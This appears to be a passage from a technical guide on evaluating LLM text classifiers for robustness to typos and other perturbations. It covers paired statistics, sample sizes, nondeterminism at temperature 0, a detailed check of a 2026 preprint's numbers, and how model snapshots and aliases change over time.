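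Treating paired results as unpaired can change the conclusion. If typos turn 35 correct answers wrong and 17 wrong answers correct, the paired interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 0.8 to 6.4 points. The unpaired interval runs from −0.4 to 7.6 points, which includes zero and so seems to leave open whether typos do any harm.

A single error rate also needs an interval, and the usual formula works badly for small sets. It gives an interval of zero width when a classifier makes no errors at all. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an error rate p on n items, with z = 1.96, it is

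(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

In the 2023 ChatGPT study, ChatGPT made 14 errors on 78 question pairs, an error rate of 17.9 percent with a confidence interval of about 11 to 28 percent. The best competing model made 22 errors. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant only if exactly one of the two models was right on at most 16 of the 78 pairs. The number of such pairs can't be worked out from the published totals.

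### How many pairs a test needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of pairs. With one run per condition it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

Here δ is the smallest drop worth detecting, and v is the variance of the scores, which is close to the share of pairs that change correctness. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power, so the test would detect a true drop of size δ four times out of five. If 10 percent of pairs change, detecting a 2-point drop takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 pairs.

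| True drop | Pairs needed if 10 percent change | Pairs needed if 20 percent change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

A pilot run gives a rough estimate of the share of pairs in which the classifier gets only one version of the message right. If that share is 10 percent, a test with 500 pairs can reliably detect an accuracy drop of about 4 points, and a test with 100 pairs can detect a drop of about 9. Many published tests are therefore too small to show that a classifier is robust. For example, if 500 pairs show a drop of 1 point, the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, so the result is not significant but a 4-point loss is still plausible.

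Repeating the test on the same messages helps less than adding new ones. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where x is an item's average score over many runs and E[σ²] is the average variance between runs on the same item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Asking for K answers per item divides only the prediction noise by K. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

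The same logic applies to perturbation seeds: extra seeds make sense mainly when labelled messages are scarce. Suppose half of the variance in the 500-pair test comes from which typos the generator happened to insert. Running five seeds would narrow the margin of error from 3.0 to 2.3 points and raise the number of requests from 1,000 to 3,000. Using those 3,000 requests to test 1,500 messages with one seed each would narrow the margin to 1.7 points.

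### Ten versions of one message

Suppose the evaluator makes ten altered versions of each of the 500 messages and again finds a drop of 6 points. Using n = 5,000 in the interval formula gives 5.1 to 6.9 points, which is far too narrow. The ten versions share one original, one correct label and one clean result, so the classifier tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong. If it always did, the 5,000 results would contain no more information than 500, and the correct interval would still be 3.0 to 9.0 points.

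Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages, a similar adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The remedy is to resample by source item:

1. Draw 500 source messages at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
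2. Take each drawn message's clean result and all ten altered results together.
3. Calculate the accuracy drop.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the drops.

If the evaluator sampled the messages by class, they draw within each class in step 1 and apply the traffic weights in step 3. If several messages came from one customer or one web form, the evaluator should draw all the messages from that customer or form together.

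For a plain accuracy drop, averaging the ten results for each message and calculating the interval from the 500 averages takes less work than resampling and gives almost the same answer. Resampling is more useful for measures such as the relative drop and the attack success rate, whose denominators also vary from sample to sample.

### Whether one model loses more than another

A significant drop for one model and a non-significant drop for another do not show that the first is less robust. Suppose adding typos to 500 inputs turns 35 of model D's correct answers wrong and 20 of its wrong answers right, while the counts for model E are 28 and 18. McNemar's statistic is 4.1 for D and 2.2 for E, so only D's drop is significant. But D's accuracy drops by 3 percentage points and E's by 2, and a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

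The evaluator has to test the difference between the drops directly. For each message, that means subtracting one model's score (1, 0 or −1) from the other's. The earlier comparison had classifier A dropping 6.0 points and classifier C 7.6 on the same 500 messages. The changes might overlap like this:

| What typos did | Messages | C's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| Both lost the answer | 20 | 0 |
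| Only C lost it | 18 | 1 |
| Only A lost it | 25 | −1 |
| Only A gained it | 15 | 1 |
| Neither changed | 422 | 0 |

The average difference is (18 + 15 − 25)/500, or 1.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 4.6, so the test can't show which of the two loses more accuracy. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 3,600 messages, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four accuracies.

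The evaluator can also subtract the models' results message by message after a direct adversarial search. The altered texts differ between the models, but the source messages are the same.

### Many comparisons at once

Testing 12 models against five kinds of noise takes 60 significance tests. If no noise had any effect, about three tests would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one such result.

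The simplest protection is to name the main comparison before running anything. For the rest, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent or below. With m tests, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The four classes from the support-desk example show the effect:

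| Class | Lost | Gained | Mid-p value | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety complaints | 12 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Refund requests | 13 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.0167 | No |
| Cancellations | 8 | 2 | 0.065 | Not reached | No |
| Order questions | 12 | 9 | 0.52 | Not reached | No |

The result for refund requests would have been significant if the evaluator had tested that class alone. The loss on safety complaints is clear even with only 25 messages, but its size is uncertain, with an interval from roughly 28 to 68 points. The sensible next step is to collect more refund requests and cancellations, since a nonsignificant result is not evidence that typos do no harm in those classes.

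When an evaluator compares 12 models, the one with the smallest drop probably did well partly by luck, as with the best of ten templates. The evaluator should measure that model's drop again on new messages before publishing it.

### The same prompt sent twice

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely next token, so identical prompts should get identical replies. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* by running five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percent between the best and worst of the identical runs. The table shows results, as percentages of questions, for GPT-4o on four of the tasks with worked examples in the prompt.

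| Task | Right in all ten runs | Right in at least one | Same answer in all ten | Same wording in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 46.0 |
| Spotting humorous name changes | 88.4 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| European history | 72.1 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 9.1 |
| College maths | 44.0 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

On college maths, 44 of the 100 questions were answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The answers varied much less between runs than their wording did, and models that wrote shorter replies were more consistent. Both findings suggest that a classifier that returns one label would be relatively stable. However, the models are from 2023 and 2024, and their providers may have changed how they serve them since.

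Newer results vary widely. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a GPT-4o-mini system at temperature 0 scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other, or 13 of 1,540 questions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tested a task much closer to prompted classification. GPT-5.4 decided twice, under nominally identical conditions, which of 1,131 records to keep, and the two runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3 percent. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run found 261 and the second 262, although the runs disagreed on 29 of them.

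An evaluator who had added typos before the second run might have attributed all 94 changes to them. These run-to-run changes tend to cancel out in the accuracy drop, but they still widen its confidence interval. If 8 percent of pairs change correctness without any typos, detecting a 2-point drop requires at least 1,570 pairs.

Some current models don't accept temperature 0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists the setting as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service, and that OpenAI's service returns an error. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which removed personal details from medical notes, Claude Opus 4.8 also could not run at that setting. Over five trials, the standard deviation of the F1 score was 0.018 for the system built on Opus and 0.002 for a single pass with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran at temperature 0. The Opus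 system also involved more steps, so temperature explains only part of the difference. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 gave 65.2 percent of the students the same score every time, and GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13.0 percent.

*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) reports repeated runs well. It ran every combination of model and prompt three times on 428 software issues and reported the average, the range and the share of issues that got the same label each time. It also reported accuracy by majority vote, which applies only if a team will send every message three times in real use.

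### Why identical requests get different replies

Computers round numbers during addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme case: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

A language model's reply to the same prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the result. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is not the main cause, because repeating the same calculation on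 the same batch gives exactly the same result.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

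*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Replies usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. A classifier that answers with one word has only a few tokens at which its replies can start to differ, whereas one that reasons first can have thousands.

Numerical precision determines how large the rounding errors are. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a small set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of 9.15 points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. On a larger maths set, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,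 which does not reason at length, varied by 0.94 points in BF16 and 0.13 in FP32. They didn't test classification.

If the evaluator runs all the clean messages at night and all the altered ones at noon, server load may differ between the two conditions. Sending both versions in one shuffled queue spreads the effects of load evenly across them.

### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman became identical. The new kernels were slower. A test job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, have since added similar modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang lost 56 percent of its speed when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer.

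Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce that overhead. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in groups of fixed size and redoes any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape and schedules requests accordingly. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and shape of the batch and works with standard kernels, but it doesn't guarantee the same reply at a different batch size. *Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a reply doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch.

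A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use such a mode for the evaluation and accept the slower speed. If a team uses a provider's service that doesn't offer the mode, it has to repeat its runs instead.

Repeatable replies make it easier to attribute a changed label to a typo, but they don't make the measured drop a more precise estimate for other messages. If a message is almost equally likely to get either of two labels, the software with repeatable replies picks the same one every time, but the choice is still close to arbitrary.

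Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, for a similar reason. In one of his examples, the model's chances of answering true-or-false items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, it always gets an item right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run stays at 1/4. Temperature 0 can also hide the effect of noise. If typos lower the chance of the correct label from 90 to 60 percent, a classifier at temperature 0 still labels the message correctly every time, while one at temperature 1 makes four times as many errors on it. The measured drop in accuracy therefore applies only to the temperature used in the test.

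## Checking a published evaluation

Readers can check many published robustness figures with only the paper, the dataset and some arithmetic. The July 2026 preprint by Ganesh and colleagues, which compares 41 open-weight models, is a good study to practise on. They describe their methods in more detail than most and recommend a specific model for messages with typos. The study's own numbers don't support that recommendation, though a team might well follow it.

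### The study

The models have between 135 million and 9 billion parameters and come from 15 families. The researchers ranked 40 of them zero-shot on eight sets of English requests. Three sets are older benchmarks (CLINC150, Banking77 and SNIPS), and two contain requests to digital assistants (MASSIVE and MTOP). The other three contain real questions to a health-supplement shop, a mattress shop and a fantasy cricket platform. The researchers used the three company sets whole and the first 500 test items of each of the others.

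Each set has one template. The MASSIVE template describes the model as an intent classifier for a voice assistant, lists the 60 labels, includes an instruction to give only the label, and ends with "Label:". The model then generates text at temperature 0 until the first line break or the 20-token limit. Its reply counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right label.

For the robustness test, the researchers altered the 500 MASSIVE requests in four ways, using one perturbation seed. The table lists the published losses for the 28 models that scored above 30 percent on clean requests, with gains shown as negative losses.

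| Change to the request | Published loss |
|---|---|
| Lower case | 0.0 for every model |
| Punctuation removed | −0.24 on average, from −1.9 to 0.8 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 2.2 on average, at most 6.4 |
| Random letter typos | 1.3 for the best model, 6.9 to 25.9 for others |

Ganesh and colleagues concluded that typos are by far the most damaging of the four. For input likely to contain typos, they recommended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost the least performance to them.

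### Losses that can't be percentage points

The researchers state that these losses are percentage points, not relative changes. But accuracy on 500 requests can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so losses such as 1.3 and 11.7 points are impossible. The figures are possible if they are relative drops. The table extends the earlier calculation from two models to all four whose typo losses appear in the text. Only the clean accuracies and the losses in the third column are published figures.

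| Model | Clean accuracy | Published loss | Net answers lost | Drop in points | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 percent | 11.7 | 42 of 359 | 8.4 | 63.4 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 percent | 1.3 | 4 of 312 | 0.8 | 61.6 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 percent | 6.9 | 22 of 321 | 4.4 | 59.8 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 percent | 25.9 | 67 of 259 | 13.4 | 38.4 percent |

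If the four published losses were arbitrary numbers, the chance that all of them would match a whole number of lost answers would be about one in 100. The word-swap figures are probably relative too, which would make the average loss from swaps about 1.3 points rather than 2.2.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still has the smallest drop after the correction. The researchers report that the other competitive models all started above 30 percent accuracy and lost at least 6.9 percent of it, so each lost at least 2 percentage points.

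The results do not support the recommendation, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct labelled more requests correctly than the other model both with and without typos. It would therefore score higher whatever share of real messages contains typos. On clean requests it leads by 47 correct answers, which is significant under McNemar's test however the two models' errors overlap. With typos the lead shrinks to nine, which would be significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most 21 requests.

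Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might overtake the other model at a higher typo rate, because it loses accuracy more slowly. But the researchers don't state the rate they used, so a team can't tell how its own messages compare. The missing rate also weakens the claim that typos do more harm than word swaps, since adding more of either can do more harm.

### The single seed

Ganesh and colleagues rightly warn that they tested only one random draw of typos. This matters less than it might seem for the gap between the two Qwen models, because the spread of results across the 500 requests already reflects the randomness of the typos.

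Typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 7.6 points less than Qwen2-7B-Instruct's. Suppose they changed the correctness of 10 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers and 16 percent of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's, and that the changes were unrelated. The 95 percent interval for the difference would then run from about 3 to 12 points, so the difference is probably real. Calculating the actual interval requires knowing how many of each model's answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which the researchers don't report. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also had the smallest drop of the 28 models, so luck probably accounts for part of the difference.

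### A perturbation that changed nothing

Converting the requests to lower case changed the scores of all 28 models by exactly 0.0. Even a harmless change usually flips a few borderline answers, so a zero for every model suggests that the text never changed.

The dataset supports this explanation. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) describe in *MASSIVE* how they had an English collection of voice-assistant requests translated into 50 languages. The English examples in the paper have no capitals, even in "new york". Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, displays the data, and the first 100 English requests are all in lower case, including names such as "moscow" and "daft punk". The site's description page, *MASSIVE 1.1*, doesn't specify whether the requests are in lower case.

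Those 100 requests come from the training part of the dataset, so they don't prove that the 500 test requests are also in lower case, but together with the 28 zeros they leave little doubt. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether letter case matters, although the researchers call lower-casing a "non-issue". To test the effect of case on this dataset, an evaluator would have to add capitals, for example by changing "wake me up at nine am on friday" to "Wake me up at nine AM on Friday" or putting the whole request in capitals.

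All 28 models had the same accuracy on identical prompts in both sets of results. If the researchers reran the models for this test, random variation between runs is unlikely to have caused the drops in accuracy attributed to typos.

The punctuation test has a milder form of the same problem. Only 18 of the 100 displayed requests contain any punctuation, nearly all of it apostrophes or dotted abbreviations such as "b. b. c." If the test requests are similar, the program changed about 90 of the 500. The average effect of −0.24 percent across all 500 would then be about −1.3 percent on the changed requests, which is still small. But none of the 18 has a question mark or a comma, so the test doesn't measure the effect of customers leaving those out.

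Counting the unchanged items would have revealed both problems before the researchers ran a single model.

### The first 500 requests

MASSIVE has 2,974 English test requests, and the study used the first 500. This selection is easy to repeat, but it could bias the sample if the file order is related to the content. In the displayed training data, similar requests are often adjacent. "Pause for ten seconds" follows "olly pause for ten seconds", and "what's playing" appears twice. One run of 21 consecutive requests has the same worker number. If the test file is ordered the same way, the first 500 requests may overrepresent some intents. They would also contain many near-copies, which would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

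The researchers acknowledge that their sample isn't random. They checked ATIS, the airline set they kept out of the rankings, and found that the most common label made up 74.6 percent of the first 500 requests but 70.8 percent of the full set. They did not check the other five sets they cut to 500.

The paper leaves Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct out of its ranking because the model's Banking77 score came from the full test set. The model's scores of 0.469 on MASSIVE and 0.529 on MTOP may also have come from full test sets. Neither score is possible with 500 items, because they would require 234.5 and 264.5 correct answers.

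The study's table of confidence results, which does use 500 MASSIVE requests, lists the same model at 0.580. If 0.469 is its score on all 2,974 requests, it got 58 percent of the first 500 right but about 45 percent of the rest. The first 500 would be much easier than the full set, and every MASSIVE accuracy in the study would be too high. A change of prompt or settings between the two runs could also explain the gap. Running one of the models on all 2,974 requests would show which explanation is right.

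Comparing figures that appear twice in a paper is quick, and here it also reveals smaller errors. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat scores 64.0 percent on MASSIVE in one table and 63.4 in another, a difference of three requests. In the discussion of SNIPS, the overall averages for BLOOM-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are 20.8 and 22.0 percent, but the ranking lists 19.2 and 20.5. The higher figures match a calculation that includes ATIS, so they are probably left over from an earlier draft.

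### Ten p-values that can't all be right

The five best models on MASSIVE answered 359, 347, 346, 344 and 343 requests correctly. Ganesh and colleagues compared them in pairs with McNemar's test and report that all ten p-values lie between 0.1422 and 0.3384, so none of the differences is significant.

In two of the ten pairs, however, the models differ by a single correct answer. For that gap, the p-value is 1 under both the exact version of the test and the version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it. Without the correction, the p-value could be as low as 0.34 only if there was just one request out of 500 that one model got right and the other got wrong.

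The two p-values that the researchers report for named pairs do fit the corrected version. Qwen2-7B-Instruct leads Llama-3.1-8B by 15 answers, so the test statistic is (15 − 1)² / 91, which gives p = 0.1422. It leads Qwen2.5-7B by 12, so the statistic is (12 − 1)² / 132, which gives p = 0.3384. Each denominator is the number of requests that only one model of the pair got right, inferred from the p-value. Both pairs include the top model, so the published range may cover only its four comparisons and not all ten.

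The conclusion holds despite the error. The six pairs without the top model differ by four answers at most, far too few to be significant. But the result doesn't show that the five models are equally good. With 91 disagreements, the 95 percent interval for the top model's lead over Llama-3.1-8B runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points, so it could be clearly better.

### Replies that no one counted

The researchers scored invalid outputs as errors and say they don't report them separately. Their error analysis had a category for replies with no recognisable intent, but they don't give a count for it.

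The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that scored zero on MASSIVE because it reached the 20-token limit before giving a label. Ganesh and colleagues explain this but still rank the model last of 40, when they should have listed it as "not measured". On ATIS, with five worked examples and the same token limit, it scored 85.8 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for always giving the most common label. The examples probably led it to answer immediately. An evaluator who repeats the test with a higher limit should also stop cutting replies at the first line break, because written reasoning usually runs over several lines.

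DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another reasoning model, had the largest typo loss, 13.4 points. If misspelled requests made it reason more often, some of that loss came from replies that the limit cut off, not from misunderstood requests.

Other low scores may have similar causes. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct labelled only 6.4 percent of the MASSIVE requests correctly, yet the published confidence figures imply that it gave its replies an average probability of at least 70 percent. Such low accuracy with such high confidence may mean that the model answered in a form that the scoring program rejects.

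Invalid outputs could also affect the comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised the average score across the eight sets in all seven matched pairs (the researchers count six, but their ranking contains seven). On MASSIVE, however, it lowered accuracy in four of the seven. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 69.4 to 62.4 percent and Llama-3.2-3B from 60.4 to 43.8. A prompt that ends with "Label:" suits a base model, which continues the text, but an instruction-tuned model may add words that stop its output from matching the label exactly. Without a count of invalid outputs, a reader can't tell how much of the drop comes from worse classification and how much from extra words.

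### Which conclusions survive

| Published conclusion | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct loses the least accuracy to typos | Holds for these requests and this unstated typo rate |
| It is the preferable model for input with typos | Fails, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct got slightly more right even with typos |
| Lower case does no harm | Untested |
| Removing punctuation does almost no harm | Weak evidence, from about 90 requests with few kinds of punctuation |
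| The top five models on MASSIVE don't differ significantly | Holds, although the published range of p-values is wrong |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is the most accurate model overall | Uncertain |
| SNIPS no longer separates good models from weak ones | Holds, since 32 of 41 models exceed 80 percent |

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 66.0 percent and Qwen2-7B-Instruct 64.6 percent over the eight sets, with the three older benchmarks counted as one. If two models typically differ in correctness on 20 percent of items, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point gap between them. The average is also a poor guide to performance on any single task. For example, Mistral shares eleventh place on MASSIVE, almost 10 points behind the leader.

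For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error on MASSIVE was to label a "play music" request as "music query". The researchers argue that the labels are probably ambiguous, because so many different models are unlikely to share a weakness. The result doesn't establish this, since the models also shared a template that calls the request a "query" twice just before asking for the label. That wording could push any model towards labels containing the same word. Running a second template that says "request" instead would test this.

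Even the best model in the study scores far below what is possible on this task. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 258 to 580 million parameters, which reached 88 to 89 percent on the full English test set. A team with several thousand labelled requests may gain more from fine-tuning a small model than from choosing carefully among the 41 in the study.

No corrected version of the preprint appears to be available as of early October 2026. The researchers plan to release all predictions and code once a journal or conference accepts the paper. With those files, anyone could count the lost answers, unchanged requests and invalid outputs directly.

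## Measuring and reporting when the model changes

A robustness figure applies to the version of the model that was tested. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime. The March version answered 84.0 percent correctly and the June version 51.1 percent. A team that tested its classifier on the March version and then let OpenAI move it to the June version would have been relying on figures for a different system.

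### What can change behind a model name

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. In 2023, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* that applications using the names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 would move to new versions automatically on 27 June. Developers could keep using the older versions until June 2024 by specifying their dated names. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI changed the model behind another alias, chat-latest, on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. It recommends other models for production use.

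The alias is only one of several things that can change:

| Part | Possible change | Possible effect on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The provider points the name to another snapshot | Any result can change |
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Any result can change |
| Serving software | New arithmetic programs or lower numerical precision | Borderline labels flip |
| Default settings | More or less reasoning, a different output limit | Replies get longer, or stop before the label |
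| Hidden instructions | The provider adds text before the evaluator's prompt | The label arrives in a different form |
| Filters | The provider blocks more messages about injuries | Safety complaints come back as refusals |
| Accepted parameters | The service stops accepting temperature 0 | The evaluator can't repeat the old settings |

A dated name rules out a change of alias and should rule out a change of weights, but it doesn't rule out the other five. A separate model can also be replaced by a setting on another model. OpenAI used to sell gpt-5-pro as a separate model, but its recommended replacement is gpt-6.1-sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". An evaluator who recorded only the new model's name would omit the reasoning mode.

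### How long a snapshot lasts

A dated model name lets others repeat a test only while the provider offers that model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

The table lists dates for models from published studies. The dates come from the summer 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* and from OpenAI's November 2026 list.

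| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

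The first row includes the version of GPT-4 that *DecodingTrust* tested, so nobody can now repeat that measurement through OpenAI's ordinary service. The last row shows that OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a team can't count on the promised six. OpenAI's list includes no reason for the shorter period. Someone complained on the company's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

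A model may also remain available after its published shutdown date. In April 2025, a user of OpenAI's community forum asked why gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 was still available seven months after its shutdown date. OpenAI also listed gpt-4-1106-preview as shut down in March 2026 in one place and as due to shut down in October in another. The safest way to check whether a model is available is to send it a request. A script can also read each model's shutdown date from OpenAI's service before every test.

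A report needs to name the service as well as the model, because Microsoft sells many of OpenAI's models through Azure on its own timetable. In September 2024, *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* stated that deployments of the 0613 version of GPT-3.5 set to update automatically would move to version 0125 from 13 November. OpenAI had moved its own alias to that version nine months earlier, so for much of 2024 two teams that both named GPT-3.5 Turbo could have been testing different models. Microsoft also first gave 27 January 2025 as the retirement date for the long-input variant of 0613, but its *Model retirements* later gave 30 April.

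Providers withdraw tools as well as models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals platform, where customers ran tests, and for stored prompts reusable by name. Evaluators should keep templates, test files and replies on storage their team controls.

### What open weights fix

A team that downloads an open model's weights can keep using them even if the provider retires the model, and can use a checksum to confirm that the file hasn't changed. If someone questions a result two years later, the team can run the same weights again.

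Besides the weights, the system includes a tokenizer and a chat template, which wraps the prompt in the markers the model expects. These come in separate files that the publisher may correct after release, so the evaluator should save them too, and record the serving software version, numerical precision and processor type. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, changing only the hardware and batch size shifted one reasoning model's maths accuracy by several points.

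Renting an open model from a hosting company brings back most of the original problem, because the company may run a compressed copy under the same name or update its software without notice. Open weights also don't make a result apply to a newer release of the same model, so a team that switches from one Llama version to the next has to test again, just as it would with a commercial model.

### Robustness Over Time

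In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested whether newer versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen withstand adversarial text better than older ones. The tests covered classification, attempts to obtain forbidden content, and the models' ability to tell true answers from invented ones.

For classification, they divided each query into a description (the instruction), a demonstration (three worked examples) and a question (the text to label). Each part could be clean or adversarial, so a two-part zero-shot query had four combinations and a three-part few-shot query had eight. The adversarial instructions came from the collection that Zhu and colleagues built for PromptRobust. One was an ordinary sentiment instruction followed by the random string "5yWbBXztUY". The clean questions came from GLUE and the adversarial ones from AdvGLUE.

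They reported accuracy with every part clean, accuracy with at least one part adversarial, and the relative drop between the two.

Their most striking results are for three GPT-3.5 snapshots classifying film reviews zero-shot. Only the instruction was adversarial, so the figures measure the effect of changes to the template, not to the customer's text. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

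| Snapshot | Clean instruction | Adversarial instruction | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 (June 2023) | 87.4 percent | 55.6 percent | 31.8 points | 36.4 percent |
| 1106 (November 2023) | 18.9 percent | 3.8 percent | 15.1 points | 79.9 percent |
| 0125 (January 2024) | 74.2 percent | 43.0 percent | 31.2 points | 42.0 percent |

Version 1106 has the smallest drop in points but the largest relative drop, so it could rank first or last for robustness, depending on the measure. Neither ranking means much, because its clean score is only 18.9 percent, and guessing between two labels would score about 50 percent. The low score most likely means that the model often ignored the answer format and the scoring program found no label to count. Liu and colleagues describe this problem in Llama models, whose replies often had the right meaning but not the exact label.

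The clean score of 74.2 percent for version 0125, in the bottom row, is probably wrong. The paper's separate table of relative drops lists 36.7 percent for version 0613 and 79.4 percent for 1106, close to the values above, but only 26.1 percent for 0125. The paper's introduction gives 0125 a clean score of 58.3 percent on the same task, and a fall from 58.3 to 43.0 percent is a relative drop of 26.2 percent, close to the table's figure. The introduction's score of 26.4 percent under adversarial text also fits the table's entry for queries in which both parts are adversarial.

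The 0125 snapshot of GPT-3.5 labelled fewer reviews correctly than 0613 with both the clean instruction and the adversarial ones, but its accuracy fell less. Measured from a clean score of 58.3 percent, 0125 lost 15.3 points while 0613 lost 31.8, and 0125's relative drop was also smaller. An evaluator who looked only at the drops would report that the upgrade had made GPT-3.5 more robust. Across all five tasks, 0125 had the smaller relative drop in 10 of the 15 zero-shot comparisons, yet Liu and colleagues judged 0613 the better version, and they warn against judging versions by the relative drop alone.

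### The day the alias moved

From 22 January 2024, Liu and colleagues also ran the classification tests every week on the aliases gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. On 16 February, OpenAI switched gpt-3.5-turbo from the 0613 snapshot to 0125. Judging by the snapshot scores, a team using that alias to classify film reviews with a clean zero-shot instruction would have seen its accuracy fall from 87.4 percent to 58.3 without changing anything, or to 74.2 if the higher figure is right after all.

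Worked examples would have reduced one part of the change. With three examples in the prompt, versions 0613 and 0125 lost only about 1 percent of their accuracy on film reviews when the instruction was adversarial. They still lost 36 and 37 percent when the reviews themselves were altered.

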